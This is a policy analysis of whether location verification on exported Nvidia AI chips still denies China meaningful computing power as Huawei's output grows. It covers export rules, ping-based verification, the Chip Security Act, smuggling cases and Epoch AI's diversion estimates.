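# The marginal value of location verification on Western AI chips as China's own chip supply grows

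## Location verification, chip diversion and the rules in force

Location verification means checking that an exported AI chip is still in the country, or at the site, where US rules allow it to be. The United States has restricted sales of its most capable AI chips to China since October 2022. Some of those chips still reach China through diversion, or smuggling, in which someone buys them in a permitted country and ships them on. Legislators, researchers and lately Nvidia, the American company whose chips dominate the market, have turned to location verification to catch this.

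Location verification works only on Western-designed chips. Chinese companies, led by Huawei, are making more AI chips. How much is it worth to block one diverted Nvidia chip when the buyer has a growing supply at home?

### What an AI chip consists of

An AI chip is a package containing one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them. The memory holds the numbers that make up an AI model and feeds them to the logic dies. The package also has fast links to other chips, because the largest models do not fit on one chip. Nvidia calls its version of these links NVLink. Data centres usually buy chips already mounted in servers, often eight to a server, and smugglers often move whole servers.

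The component that limits speed depends on the job. Training a large model takes a lot of arithmetic and constant communication between chips. Generating text mainly strains memory, because the chip has to read the model's weights from HBM again for each new word or part of a word. When the chip serves few users at once, its logic dies are idle much of the time.

Analysts add up different kinds of chip using the H100-equivalent (H100e). One H100e is the peak rate at which Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs operations on 8-bit numbers. That rate is roughly 2,000 trillion operations a second. A chip with half that peak counts as 0.5 H100e. The approximate figures below come from Nvidia's published specifications.

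| Chip | H100e | Memory | Memory speed | Link speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.15 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| H100 | 1 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| H200 | 1 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 2.3 | 192 GB | 8 TB/s | 1,800 GB/s |

H100e is a reasonable unit for counting chips but a poor one for comparing what they can do. The H100 and H200 count the same, although the H200's memory delivers data over 40 per cent faster. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China to stay under the American limits, counts as about a seventh of an H100 but reads its memory faster than an H100 does. A data centre full of H20s could therefore have a low H100e total and still be quite good at generating text. The unit also leaves out software, power consumption, breakdowns and the share of its peak performance that a chip reaches in practice.

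### What the export controls forbid

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, issued its first controls on AI chips in October 2022. They mainly targeted China, Hong Kong and Macau, and BIS updated them in October 2023 and three times in 2024, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

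Since the 2023 update, the controls have set thresholds mainly by "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. A data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more needs an export licence for China. An H100 scores about 15,800 and an H20 about 2,400.

An exporter needs a licence to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips go to a subsidiary elsewhere. This ownership test dates from November 2023, and BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated it in May. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added a worldwide licence requirement. BIS has paused enforcement of that rule's newer, destination-based tests, but the ownership test remains in force, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq.

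A rule in effect since 15 January 2026 makes an exception to the ban. BIS will consider licences for the H200 and weaker chips if the exporter certifies, among other things, that American customers have enough supply and that the Chinese recipient has adequate security procedures. Chips from the next generation, Blackwell, remain banned. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under licence, so the exception currently lets few chips through.

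### How diversion works

A licence requirement takes effect at the moment of sale, but diversion happens afterwards. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the usual pattern in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. American officials who later try to locate the chips may have nobody to ask. A consignment may be a handful of chips or as many as 10,000, enough to fill a data centre.

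Investigators have uncovered several ways of diverting chips. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, in a letter to the Commerce Secretary (U.S. Senate, 2026), list a ring that bought Nvidia chips through straw purchasers and removed the manufacturer's labels, a network that ran through Malaysia and Thailand, and three people in Singapore whom prosecutors charged over paperwork that falsely named Malaysia as the destination. The latest case they cite is an indictment of employees of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker. Prosecutors allege that the group built dummy servers, used hair dryers to loosen the labels on the real ones, and stuck those labels on the dummies for auditors to find.

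The hair dryer case is a good argument for testing the chips themselves instead of relying on in-person inspections. An auditor who reads serial numbers off stickers cannot confirm what is inside the server. A dummy server has no Nvidia chip, so it would fail a test that only a genuine chip can pass.

### Ping-based verification, step by step

Ping-based verification uses a digital signature to identify the responding chip and measures the response time to calculate the maximum distance to it.

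1. During manufacture the chip receives a private key, a secret number that should never leave it. The manufacturer keeps a matching public certificate, with which anyone can check the chip's signatures but nobody can forge them.
2. A landmark server, a computer at a known and trusted location, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock. This is the challenge.
3. The chip signs the random number with its private key and sends the result back.
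4. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature against the certificate.
5. The verifier works out the greatest possible distance from the elapsed time. If t is the round-trip time and v the speed of the signal, the chip can be no farther away than v × t ÷ 2. The division by two is there because the signal has to go out and come back.

If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,500 km of the server, whatever route the signal takes, because light covers about 3,000 km in that time and the signal has to travel both ways. Signals in ordinary optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the limit shrinks to about 1,000 km if the whole route is assumed to be fibre. This tighter limit is more useful but less secure, because a cheat could send part of the traffic by radio, which travels at nearly the speed of light.

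Whether 1,500 km is precise enough depends on the server's location. Kuala Lumpur is roughly 1,900 km from the Chinese island of Hainan, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server there rules out both Hainan and the Chinese mainland. A server in Hanoi, less than 150 km from the Chinese border, would need a reply in under a millisecond to rule out both. Verifiers can also narrow the area by using several landmarks, since the chip must lie where all the circles overlap.

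A smuggler cannot make a chip in China appear to be in Malaysia by having a computer in Malaysia answer for it, provided the chip's key is secure. The computer cannot sign the random number itself, so it has to forward the number to China and wait for the signature, which adds a measurable delay. To cheat, the smuggler would have to extract the key from the chip or learn the random numbers in advance.

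Congestion, a roundabout route or slow signing can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make it seem nearer. A quick reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is where it should be, while a slow reply proves very little. No reply might mean that the chip was smuggled, that its server is broken or that it is still in a warehouse. When the reply is slow or missing, someone has to check in person. The test does not switch off a missing chip or show where it went.

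Location verification also doesn't show who is using a chip that hasn't moved. A Chinese company can rent time on chips in a foreign data centre that passes every location ping. The Commerce Department addressed such rentals in a separate remote-access rule on 16 November, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

Transformer gives two reasons against satellite positioning: the signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre, and they are easy to fake. Timing also reveals less, since the verifier learns only a maximum distance and nothing about the data on the chip. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* finds timing the most promising of the methods it compares, and the institute considers a software-only version feasible in the near future. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University, takes up the harder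 question of how much smuggling such verification would stop, and at what price.

### Why Chinese chips fall outside

Location verification depends on the chip's designer, which has to provide the key, vouch for the certificate and supply software that answers the challenge. American law can put pressure on Nvidia to do so, because Nvidia is an American company and wants permission to export. Huawei has no such reason to register its chips with an American landmark server, and a chip it sells to a customer in Shenzhen never passes through an export process that BIS could attach conditions to. A Chinese chip in a Chinese data centre has also not been diverted, so there would be nothing to detect. Verification can therefore affect only the part of China's computing power that comes from diverted chips, and better timing or stronger keys would not change this.

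### The Chip Security Act

The main attempt to write location verification into law is the Chip Security Act, which Cotton introduced in the Senate in May 2025 and Huizenga introduced in the House with colleagues from both parties. The original Senate text gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days from enactment to require covered chips to carry location verification mechanisms.

The bill has since become softer. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026, by 42–0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The most detailed later wording is in Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he offered on 28 June as an addition to the House's annual defence bill. It gives Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism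 must allow reliable verification of whether the chip has gone to a destination of concern.

That phrase covers more than pings, so Commerce could comply with the Act without using them. It may choose on-site audits or inventories, periodic attestations by a trustworthy company that it still controls all its chips, ping-based verification through a landmark server, or anything else that gives "significant confidence". It may also set different requirements for different regions and companies.

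Nothing in the same text directs Commerce to require kill switches, geofencing (software that stops a chip working outside a set area) or physical changes to hardware for location checks. This does not quite prohibit Commerce from requiring them, but it shows what the sponsors were prepared to promise the industry. The requirements do not cover chips inside the United States or chips not designed or marketed for data centres. Because the duty arises when a chip is exported or transferred, it seems not to apply to chips already abroad until someone moves or transfers them.

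In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Laiba Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, identifies two weaknesses in the March version. The audits are "periodic" but need not be random or unannounced, so a dishonest operator may have time to prepare for them. The deadlines are also long. An assessment of stronger mechanisms is due two years after enactment, and Commerce may take two more years to require them, so the requirement could come as late as four years after enactment. The June text keeps both features and loosens a third. Under the committee's version, the final rule includes a duty to report chips that fail verification, but under the June text it "may include" one.

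Huizenga's text includes a waiver that bears directly on the growth of Chinese supply. Commerce must assess every year how competitive foreign chips are with American ones, and it may waive the Act's requirements if three conditions are all met: the mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness, they are inconsistent with national security, and existing export-control powers have failed to deal with problems caused by a "sufficient volume" of foreign chips that the Act does not cover. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. The drafters therefore foresaw that tracking American chips might stop making sense if too many untracked chips were on the market, but they did not say how many that would be.

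The industry's stated objection has been that tracking may not be feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to the summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had said privately, but never in writing, that they could do the tracking. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine.

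By early December 2026 the Act was close to passing but not yet law. It was moving through Congress as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Chow (2026) reported in July, in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, that the Senate's version would include three chip bills. The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026).

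Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the package for the first time on 3 December, according to a Politico report carried in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed and says the text is days from release. The other two bills would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. The final wording on chip security could still differ from Huizenga's June draft.

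### Fleet Intelligence and the hearing of 3 December

Nvidia has built software that can estimate a chip's approximate location, partly from the time it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers, according to a Reuters report relayed by TechInformed. Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 in *Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management*. It presented the software as an optional aid for monitoring temperature, power use and faults, and insisted that its chips contained no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. Nvidia made the software generally available as Fleet Intelligence in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026).

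The customer installs a small program on each server to send readings to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia describes the identity check in *Introducing NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence*. The program collects measurements of the chip's state, and the chip signs them with a certificate stored on the device. A remote service then compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on request. It works on the Blackwell generation and its successor, Vera Rubin, but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. The tool can still monitor Hopper chips in other ways.

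In its description, Nvidia does not explain how the service determines a chip's location. If Nvidia times the signed reply itself, a relay in Malaysia would not help a smuggler. But if it times ordinary network traffic and checks signatures separately, the relay could supply the fast response while the chip in China supplies the signature more slowly.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, will have to use the previously optional Fleet Intelligence so that BIS can audit the identity and location of their chips, IANS reports. Nvidia set this requirement as a condition of doing business and could relax it again, and it covers only one kind of customer. A shell company that plans to disappear within weeks is unlikely to install the software, though its absence from the system might attract attention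 sooner.

Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, appeared before Scott's committee. In 2025 Huang had said there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. This time he said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He did not estimate the scale of the smuggling and maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. In his written testimony, he presents Fleet Intelligence as a way to detect and prevent smuggling but concedes that no company can stop the trade alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

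In June 2025, Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation for possible export violations. Huang also told the senators that Nvidia did so because, when it inspected Megaspeed's data centres, it got the impression that the company did not want anyone to look at some of the boxes. He has said he believes Megaspeed had not diverted chips. A chip in a sealed box cannot respond to a ping, so verification would have flagged those boxes too, and an inspector would still have had to open them.

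## The two arguments and what marginal value measures

Stopping a chip from being diverted to China is worthwhile only if it leaves China with less computing power than it would otherwise have. People who agree that smuggling happens still disagree about how large that reduction is and whether it is shrinking. Most of them write about export controls in general, so applying their arguments to location verification often takes an extra step of reasoning.

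### Why the value might decline

The case for a falling value goes roughly like this:

1. China's domestic supply of AI chips is growing fast.
2. Chinese chips can do the same work as diverted ones, if necessary in larger numbers.
3. Each diverted chip therefore adds less to what China can already do.
4. Verification costs as much as before.
5. So each dollar spent on verification achieves less every year.

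Jensen Huang has argued that Chinese chips are plentiful and good enough. In April 2026 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel questioned him for more than half an hour about selling chips to China. Huang said that China had plenty of logic dies and memory, that Huawei had just had the best year in its history, and that Chinese buyers make up for a weaker chip by using twice as many. In his view, China has so much spare electricity that it can use inefficient chips. He added that China had already passed whatever threshold of computing power Americans were worried about. He repeated the argument on television in May, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*.

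An opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) makes a narrower claim, limited to deployment (running finished models for users). It argues that once Chinese chips are adequate for deployment, a reliable supply matters more than a gain in efficiency.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) criticises the Chip Security Act, arguing that such controls rest on an outdated, hardware-centred view of AI. This argument differs from Huang's. If hardware matters less, every chip matters less, whoever made it, and verification would lose value even if Huawei's chip production did not grow.

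Huang doesn't extend his argument to location verification. He wants permission to sell chips in China, which is different from saying that smuggling is harmless, and in his December testimony he called diversion unacceptable.

The premise that the cost of verification stays constant gets less attention than the others. It is a reasonable starting point, because landmark servers and inspectors cost much the same whether Huawei makes 100,000 chips a year or two million. CSET judges the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and warns that verification's shortcomings limit its net value. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) objects that showing a tracking network to be feasible does not show that it is worth having, and that few people have studied the trade-offs.

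### Why the value might last

The opposing case also starts from Chinese supply:

1. China's domestic supply stays small, because export controls on chipmaking equipment limit what its factories can produce.
2. Western chips can do work that Chinese chips cannot do, or can do it far better.
3. Chinese demand exceeds supply, so a buyer who loses a diverted chip has trouble finding an equivalent.
4. Blocking diverted chips therefore still denies China a lot.

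Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, put the case in *China's AI Chip Deficit* in December 2025. He estimated that Huawei would produce about 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 2 per cent in 2027, even on assumptions he considered very aggressive. He expects China's shortage to get worse because its output is growing linearly while demand grows exponentially. He was arguing against licensing H200 sales, so he too was not writing about verification.

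David Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, did make the connection in Senate testimony in June. He said that Chinese chips were weaker and scarcer than American ones, cited an estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power, and urged Congress to pass the Chip Security Act. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, told Transformer the year before that Nvidia's Blackwell chips were far better than anything China could make. Patel made much the same case to Huang, but as devil's advocate, after saying at the start that he didn't know what he thought about selling chips to China.

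Supporters of the Act also address cost. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025) describes ping-based verification as a cheap deterrent, and a particularly strong one against large data-centre projects, because their operators would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips.

The premises conflict less than they seem to, because output can grow fast and still be small if it starts from very little. Patel accused Huang of holding two incompatible views, that Nvidia would win in China because its chips were much better and that China would do the same things without them. Huang replied that people without a better option take the only one they have. Both views can be partly true, because a buyer who loses an Nvidia server may settle for a Huawei one and get less done with it. The important questions are how much less the buyer gets done and whether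 the Huawei server was available at all.

*DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), connects the two arguments. It argues that for export controls to succeed, the United States has to prevent large-scale smuggling and also keep Huawei and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, from offering a viable alternative to Nvidia and its Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC. If that is right, the value of location verification depends partly on controls over chipmaking equipment, which verification cannot enforce.

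### Denied compute

The quantity in dispute is denied compute, the computing power that China ends up without because of verification:

denied compute = e × (1 − r) × S

S is the diverted compute, the computing power that smugglers would bring into China if nobody verified chip locations. The prevention rate, e, is the fraction of S that verification stops. The replacement rate, r, is the fraction of the stopped computing power that buyers replace from other sources.

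Nobody has counted S in full. McGuire (2026) writes in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that getting a full count was the most important aim of the December hearings.

The prevention rate differs from the detection rate. A system that flags a missing chip a month after it reached Shenzhen has detected the smuggling too late to prevent it. Detection can still prevent smuggling if it leads investigators to the smuggler before the next shipment, or if the risk of being detected deters the smuggler altogether. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote CSET's study, describes both effects in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) and calls the extent of the deterrence "unknowable".

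No one expects e to reach 1. In a letter from Senator Tom Cotton's office, the sponsors of the Chip Security Act concede that "no tool is foolproof." IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* argues that a mechanism can be valuable even if smugglers can evade it, as long as evasion raises their costs. Evasion belongs only in e, to avoid double counting. A smuggler who fakes a location or switches to an older Nvidia chip that doesn't answer pings keeps e down, while a buyer who gives up on smuggled chips and turns to Huawei pushes r up.

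Replacement has to be measured for China as a whole, because one buyer can replace its lost chips without the country doing so. Suppose verification stops 1,000 chips on their way to a company in Hangzhou, and the company buys Huawei chips instead. If Huawei makes extra chips to fill the order, China has replaced some or all of what it lost. If Huawei was already selling every chip it could make, some other Chinese buyer now goes without, and China has replaced nothing.

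So r depends more on whether Chinese factories have slack than on how much they produce. Patel asked Huang why Huawei would exactly replace the chips Nvidia did not ship. Huang answered that China's chip industry was gigantic, and he had earlier pointed to Huawei's record year as evidence that it could make enough chips. A record year shows that Huawei sold a lot of chips, but a company that sells every chip it makes has none left for new customers. Evidence of unsold Chinese AI chips, or of factories that could quickly increase output, would support Huang's position much better.

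Buyers can also turn to legal imports or to rented chips abroad. As McGuire describes it, the remote-access rule of 16 November bars China from renting large quantities of the chips it may not buy. If officials enforce the rule, one of the easier substitutes becomes harder to get and r falls. Policy has not always restricted these substitutes. In February the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) pointed out that Washington was reopening H200 sales while Congress was trying to restrict rentals, which left it unclear what the United States wanted to achieve.

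Over several years, r could include chips that don't exist yet. Huang told Patel that shutting Nvidia out had accelerated the Chinese chip industry. If he is right, part of Huawei's future output would be a delayed replacement for American chips. Feith answers that Beijing wanted self-reliance long before the controls and that relaxing them would only subsidise the effort. A replacement rate therefore needs a time span, because it could be close to zero over three months and much higher over five years.

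### The share of China's total

How much the denied compute matters to China as a whole depends on its share of all the compute China would have without verification. That total is the sum of domestic supply (D), legal imports (L), remote access (R) and diverted compute (S).

share denied = e × (1 − r) × S ÷ (D + L + R + S)

The capital R for rented chips is unrelated to the small r for replacement. All four quantities have to be measured on the same basis, either one year's additions or everything in use. One year's additions are better for assessing verification, because verification can't affect chips that are already in China.

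The figures in this example are invented, and quantities are in thousands of H100e. Throughout, legal imports and remote access total 1,500, and verification stops 40 per cent of diversion.

| Case | S | D | r | Denied compute | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 500 | 1,000 | 0.25 | 150 | 5% |
| D doubles | 500 | 2,000 | 0.25 | 150 | 3.75% |
| D doubles and buyers replace half | 500 | 2,000 | 0.5 | 100 | 2.5% |
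| D doubles and diversion falls | 300 | 2,000 | 0.25 | 90 | 2.4% |
| D doubles and diverted chips become 2.5 times as powerful | 1,250 | 2,000 | 0.25 | 375 | 7.9% |

At the starting point, verification stops 40 per cent of 500, or 200. Buyers replace a quarter of that, or 50, so China loses 150, which is 5 per cent of the 3,000 it would otherwise have had.

When domestic supply (D) doubles and nothing else changes, the total rises to 4,000 and the share drops to 3.75 per cent. The denied compute is still 150, because D isn't in its formula. Growth in Chinese output can reduce the denied compute only by changing something else. It may give buyers more alternatives, which raises r, or make them less willing to pay a smuggler's prices, which reduces S. The waiver in Huizenga's amendment depends partly on the volume of foreign chips, but a large volume alone would not show that either change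 had happened.

S can also fall for reasons unrelated to Huawei. Transformer notes that relaxing the controls on some Nvidia chips would probably reduce demand for smuggled ones. Each licensed sale that replaces a smuggled chip moves computing power from S to L, which leaves China's total unchanged but reduces the amount that verification can affect. In the same Transformer article, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says that location verification makes sense only while the American government cares about restricting China's access to chips, and he doubts that this will last.

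In the last case in the table, smugglers bring in the same number of chips, but each is 2.5 times as powerful, slightly more than the step from an H100 to a B200. The denied compute rises to 375 and its share to 7.9 per cent, even though domestic supply has doubled. More powerful chips also affect how the premise of constant cost applies, because if verification costs the same per chip as before, its cost per denied H100e falls by 60 per cent.

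With e and r fixed, the share holds steady if diverted compute, S, grows at the same rate as D, L and R combined. When D doubles in the example, those three together grow by 40 per cent, from 2,500 to 3,500. Diverted compute would also have to grow by 40 per cent, to 700, to keep the share at 5 per cent.

### When to use the share and when to use the amount

Participants in the debate use both measures, often without saying so. Feith gives a share, a third of China's computing power, while Tavenner gives an amount by converting an estimate of smuggled chips into one or two leading AI supercomputers. Both figures describe S, all the diverted compute, but verification would deny only part of it. At the example's rates, it would deny 30 per cent of S, so if S is a third of China's total, verification would deny a tenth of that total.

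The share is the right measure if capability rises with the logarithm of computing power, that is, if every doubling brings the same improvement. If C is China's total, capability then equals a constant plus b × ln(C). Taking away a share s leaves C × (1 − s), so capability falls by −b × ln(1 − s), which does not depend on C. Losing 5 per cent therefore does the same damage to a country with three million H100e as to one with 30 million, and a fixed amount of denied compute does less damage as the total grows.

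A share can also be converted into a delay. Suppose verification has run long enough for the same share, s, to be missing from everything China uses, and China's total doubles every year (another invented figure). China then needs log₂(1 ÷ (1 − s)) years to grow back what it lost, which is 20 days for a share of 3.75 per cent, 27 days for 5 per cent and 43 days for 7.9 per cent.

A delay as short as four weeks is valuable only if somebody uses the time. In Patel's example of why a lead matters, Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos for a month so that American companies could first repair the security flaws it had found.

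The share is also a suitable measure for anyone who thinks of America's lead as a ratio. If verification removes 5 per cent of China's computing power, the ratio of American to Chinese computing power rises by about 5.3 per cent, whatever the American total. McGuire's comparison of Huawei with Nvidia is therefore only indirect evidence on the value of verification. Nvidia could double its sales to American companies and halve Huawei's percentage without changing how much a smuggled server adds to China's computing power.

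The amount is the better measure if a threshold matters, such as the number of chips that one large training run requires. In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas puts the training of GPT-4 at about 25,000 chips and the largest American runs at the time of writing at about 100,000, and he expects a single leading model to need millions by 2030. The example's denied compute of 150,000 H100e would fill one and a half clusters of 100,000 H100s, however many Huawei chips are running inference for customers elsewhere.

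A threshold can also make denying compute worthless. If a developer needs 100,000 H100e and has 400,000, losing 150,000 won't stop the run. Huang in effect made this argument to Patel when he said that China was already past the threshold. But he was talking about an existing model, and the requirement keeps rising. McGuire reports that the computing power behind a leading training run has grown by an average factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. If the number of H100e needed grew as fast, a run that needs 100,000 today would need 420,000 in a year, and the 150,000 denied would fall from one and a half times the requirement to about a third of it. Longer runs and better use of each chip would reduce the increase. A rising threshold can leave China short again, but it also makes a fixed amount of diverted compute less likely to determine whether China reaches the threshold.

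Patel rejected the idea of a threshold and said that any marginal computing power helps. This alone does not show that the value of blocking chips lasts, because on a logarithmic curve every extra chip also helps, but less than the one before. His better argument is about deployment, where a million AI hackers are much more dangerous than a thousand. If the harm is proportional to the number of copies of a model that China can run, each denied H100e removes the same number of copies whatever the total, and the right measure is again the number of H100e denied.

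### One more chip and one developer

Denied compute is the total that verification keeps from China, while marginal value is what blocking one more unit is worth. The two can move in opposite directions. In the example, stopping one more H100e denies China 0.75 H100e, because buyers replace the other 0.25. If diversion doubles to 1,000 and the replacement rate rises to 0.5, denied compute rises from 150 to 200, but each additional H100e stopped denies only 0.5. One side could then correctly say that each blocked unit counts for less, even as the other correctly says that verification denies more compute in total.

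Marginal value also depends on whether it is measured per chip or per H100e. If the typical smuggled chip goes from 1 to 2.5 H100e while the replacement rate rises from 0.25 to 0.5, stopping one chip denies 1.25 H100e, up from 0.75, even though replacement has become easier.

For someone deciding how much to spend, the useful margin is the prevention rate, e. At the starting point, raising e by one percentage point denies China another 3,750 H100e. That figure doesn't fall as Chinese output grows unless r rises or S falls.

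National totals can also hide large effects on a single company. Harithas argues that China needs only one developer with enough concentrated computing power to match the American leaders, so the totals are not what matters. Diverted chips may be spread unevenly among companies. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Chinese developer DeepSeek built its models on a mixture of chips bought before the ban, sanctioned imports and smuggled hardware.

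Suppose one developer would have had 200,000 H100e, including 60,000 of the 150,000 denied in the example. China loses 5 per cent of its computing power, but this developer loses 30 per cent. Whether that difference lasts depends on how easily chips move between companies. Harithas expects Beijing to pool them so that at least one laboratory can keep up. If it does, the developer it favours can draw on the national total, and the loss falls on everyone else. If companies keep their own chips, the developer's 30 per cent loss is the more relevant figure.

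### Two extreme cases

Suppose first that Chinese factories could supply unlimited chips as good as Nvidia's at the same price. Anyone who lost a smuggled chip would order a Chinese one, so r would be 1 and the denied compute would be zero. Nobody would pay a smuggler's premium, so S would also be zero. Verification would then have no value by either measure, but it would still have costs. The declining-value argument is right in this extreme case. But while Chinese buyers are still waiting for chips, r can stay well below 1 even if output grows quickly.

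If Chinese chips could only run finished models, D would drop out of the total for training. In the example, that would leave 2,000, with 1,500 from legal imports and remote access and 500 from diversion. Losing 150 would then reduce what China could train with by 7.5 per cent, and a tenfold increase in Huawei's output would seem to make no difference.

Growth in Chinese output would have some effect on the share lost, because developers also use Western chips to run models. If half of the 2,000 are used for that, 1,000 are left for training, and a loss of 150 that falls entirely on training takes 15 per cent of them. As more Chinese chips arrive, developers can run models on those instead and free the Western chips for training, until all 2,000 are available and the loss falls to 7.5 per cent. After that, further growth in Chinese output would have no effect on the share.

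## How much of China's computing power comes from diverted chips

Location verification can deny China at most the computing power that smugglers would otherwise bring in. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, gives the most detailed public estimate. Its median is 660,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

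The median estimate would be about a third of the AI computing power inside China and about 3 per cent of the world's. David Feith also quoted a figure of one third to the Senate. At the top of the interval, smuggled chips would provide most of the computing power in China. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered the country, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### How Epoch AI arrived at 660,000

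Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling into China in two ways, from evidence of chips leaving legal supply chains and from evidence of chips on sale inside China. The two estimates should roughly agree, because a smuggled chip has to be both diverted and resold.

Epoch AI based its diversion estimate on allegations from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts it knew had failed. The remaining allegations add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for nearly nine-tenths of that computing power.

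In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that employees sent servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company, which passed them on to China. Epoch AI estimates that these servers held roughly 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. The buyer was reportedly OBON, a firm in Bangkok (Grunewald 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). Grunewald points out that the servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. Prosecutors give a figure only for the servers that reached China in April and May 2025, $510 million, but they allege that most of the others went there too. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China.

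Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose unopened boxes Huang described to senators, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and found about 86,000 of them. Epoch AI estimates that the missing 50,000 are equivalent to 111,000 H100s and allows that anywhere from none to all of them went to China.

The evidence on Megaspeed has become more contradictory since Epoch AI published its estimate. According to Grunewald, Nvidia later said that it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, but did not say how many it found there. Nvidia told American officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

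Epoch AI discounts the allegations by about a fifth at the median for inaccurate reporting, then scales them up to account for undiscovered cases. The scaling depends on the detection rate, the fraction of all diversion that investigators or journalists have discovered. Epoch AI uses a median of 25 per cent and a range of 10 to 80 per cent, although a note in the same report gives the upper end as 60 per cent. It bases this partly on detection rates of 25 per cent for tax evasion and 33 per cent for corporate fraud, and also reasons that catching a repeat offender exposes earlier deals.

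In a simplified calculation, the estimate of total diversion depends heavily on the share assumed to have been detected. Three-quarters of the Super Micro total, half of the Megaspeed total and all of the smaller cases come to about 190,000 H100e, or about 150,000 after the discount for reporting. If that is a quarter of all diversion, the total is about 610,000 H100e. If it is 10 per cent, the total is 1.5 million, and if it is 80 per cent, the total is 190,000.

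Epoch AI's own simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for each uncertain input, gives a median of 530,000 and an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of the interval's width therefore comes from uncertainty about the detection rate.

The assumption about Megaspeed affects the estimate less than the detection rate does, but still substantially. If Megaspeed diverted no chips, the simplified total falls from 610,000 to about 430,000. A later allegation would raise the estimate. Grunewald cites reporting by The Information that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. That would be more chips than in all the allegations Epoch AI lists, but it is unclear how many of the 240,000 Megaspeed bought.

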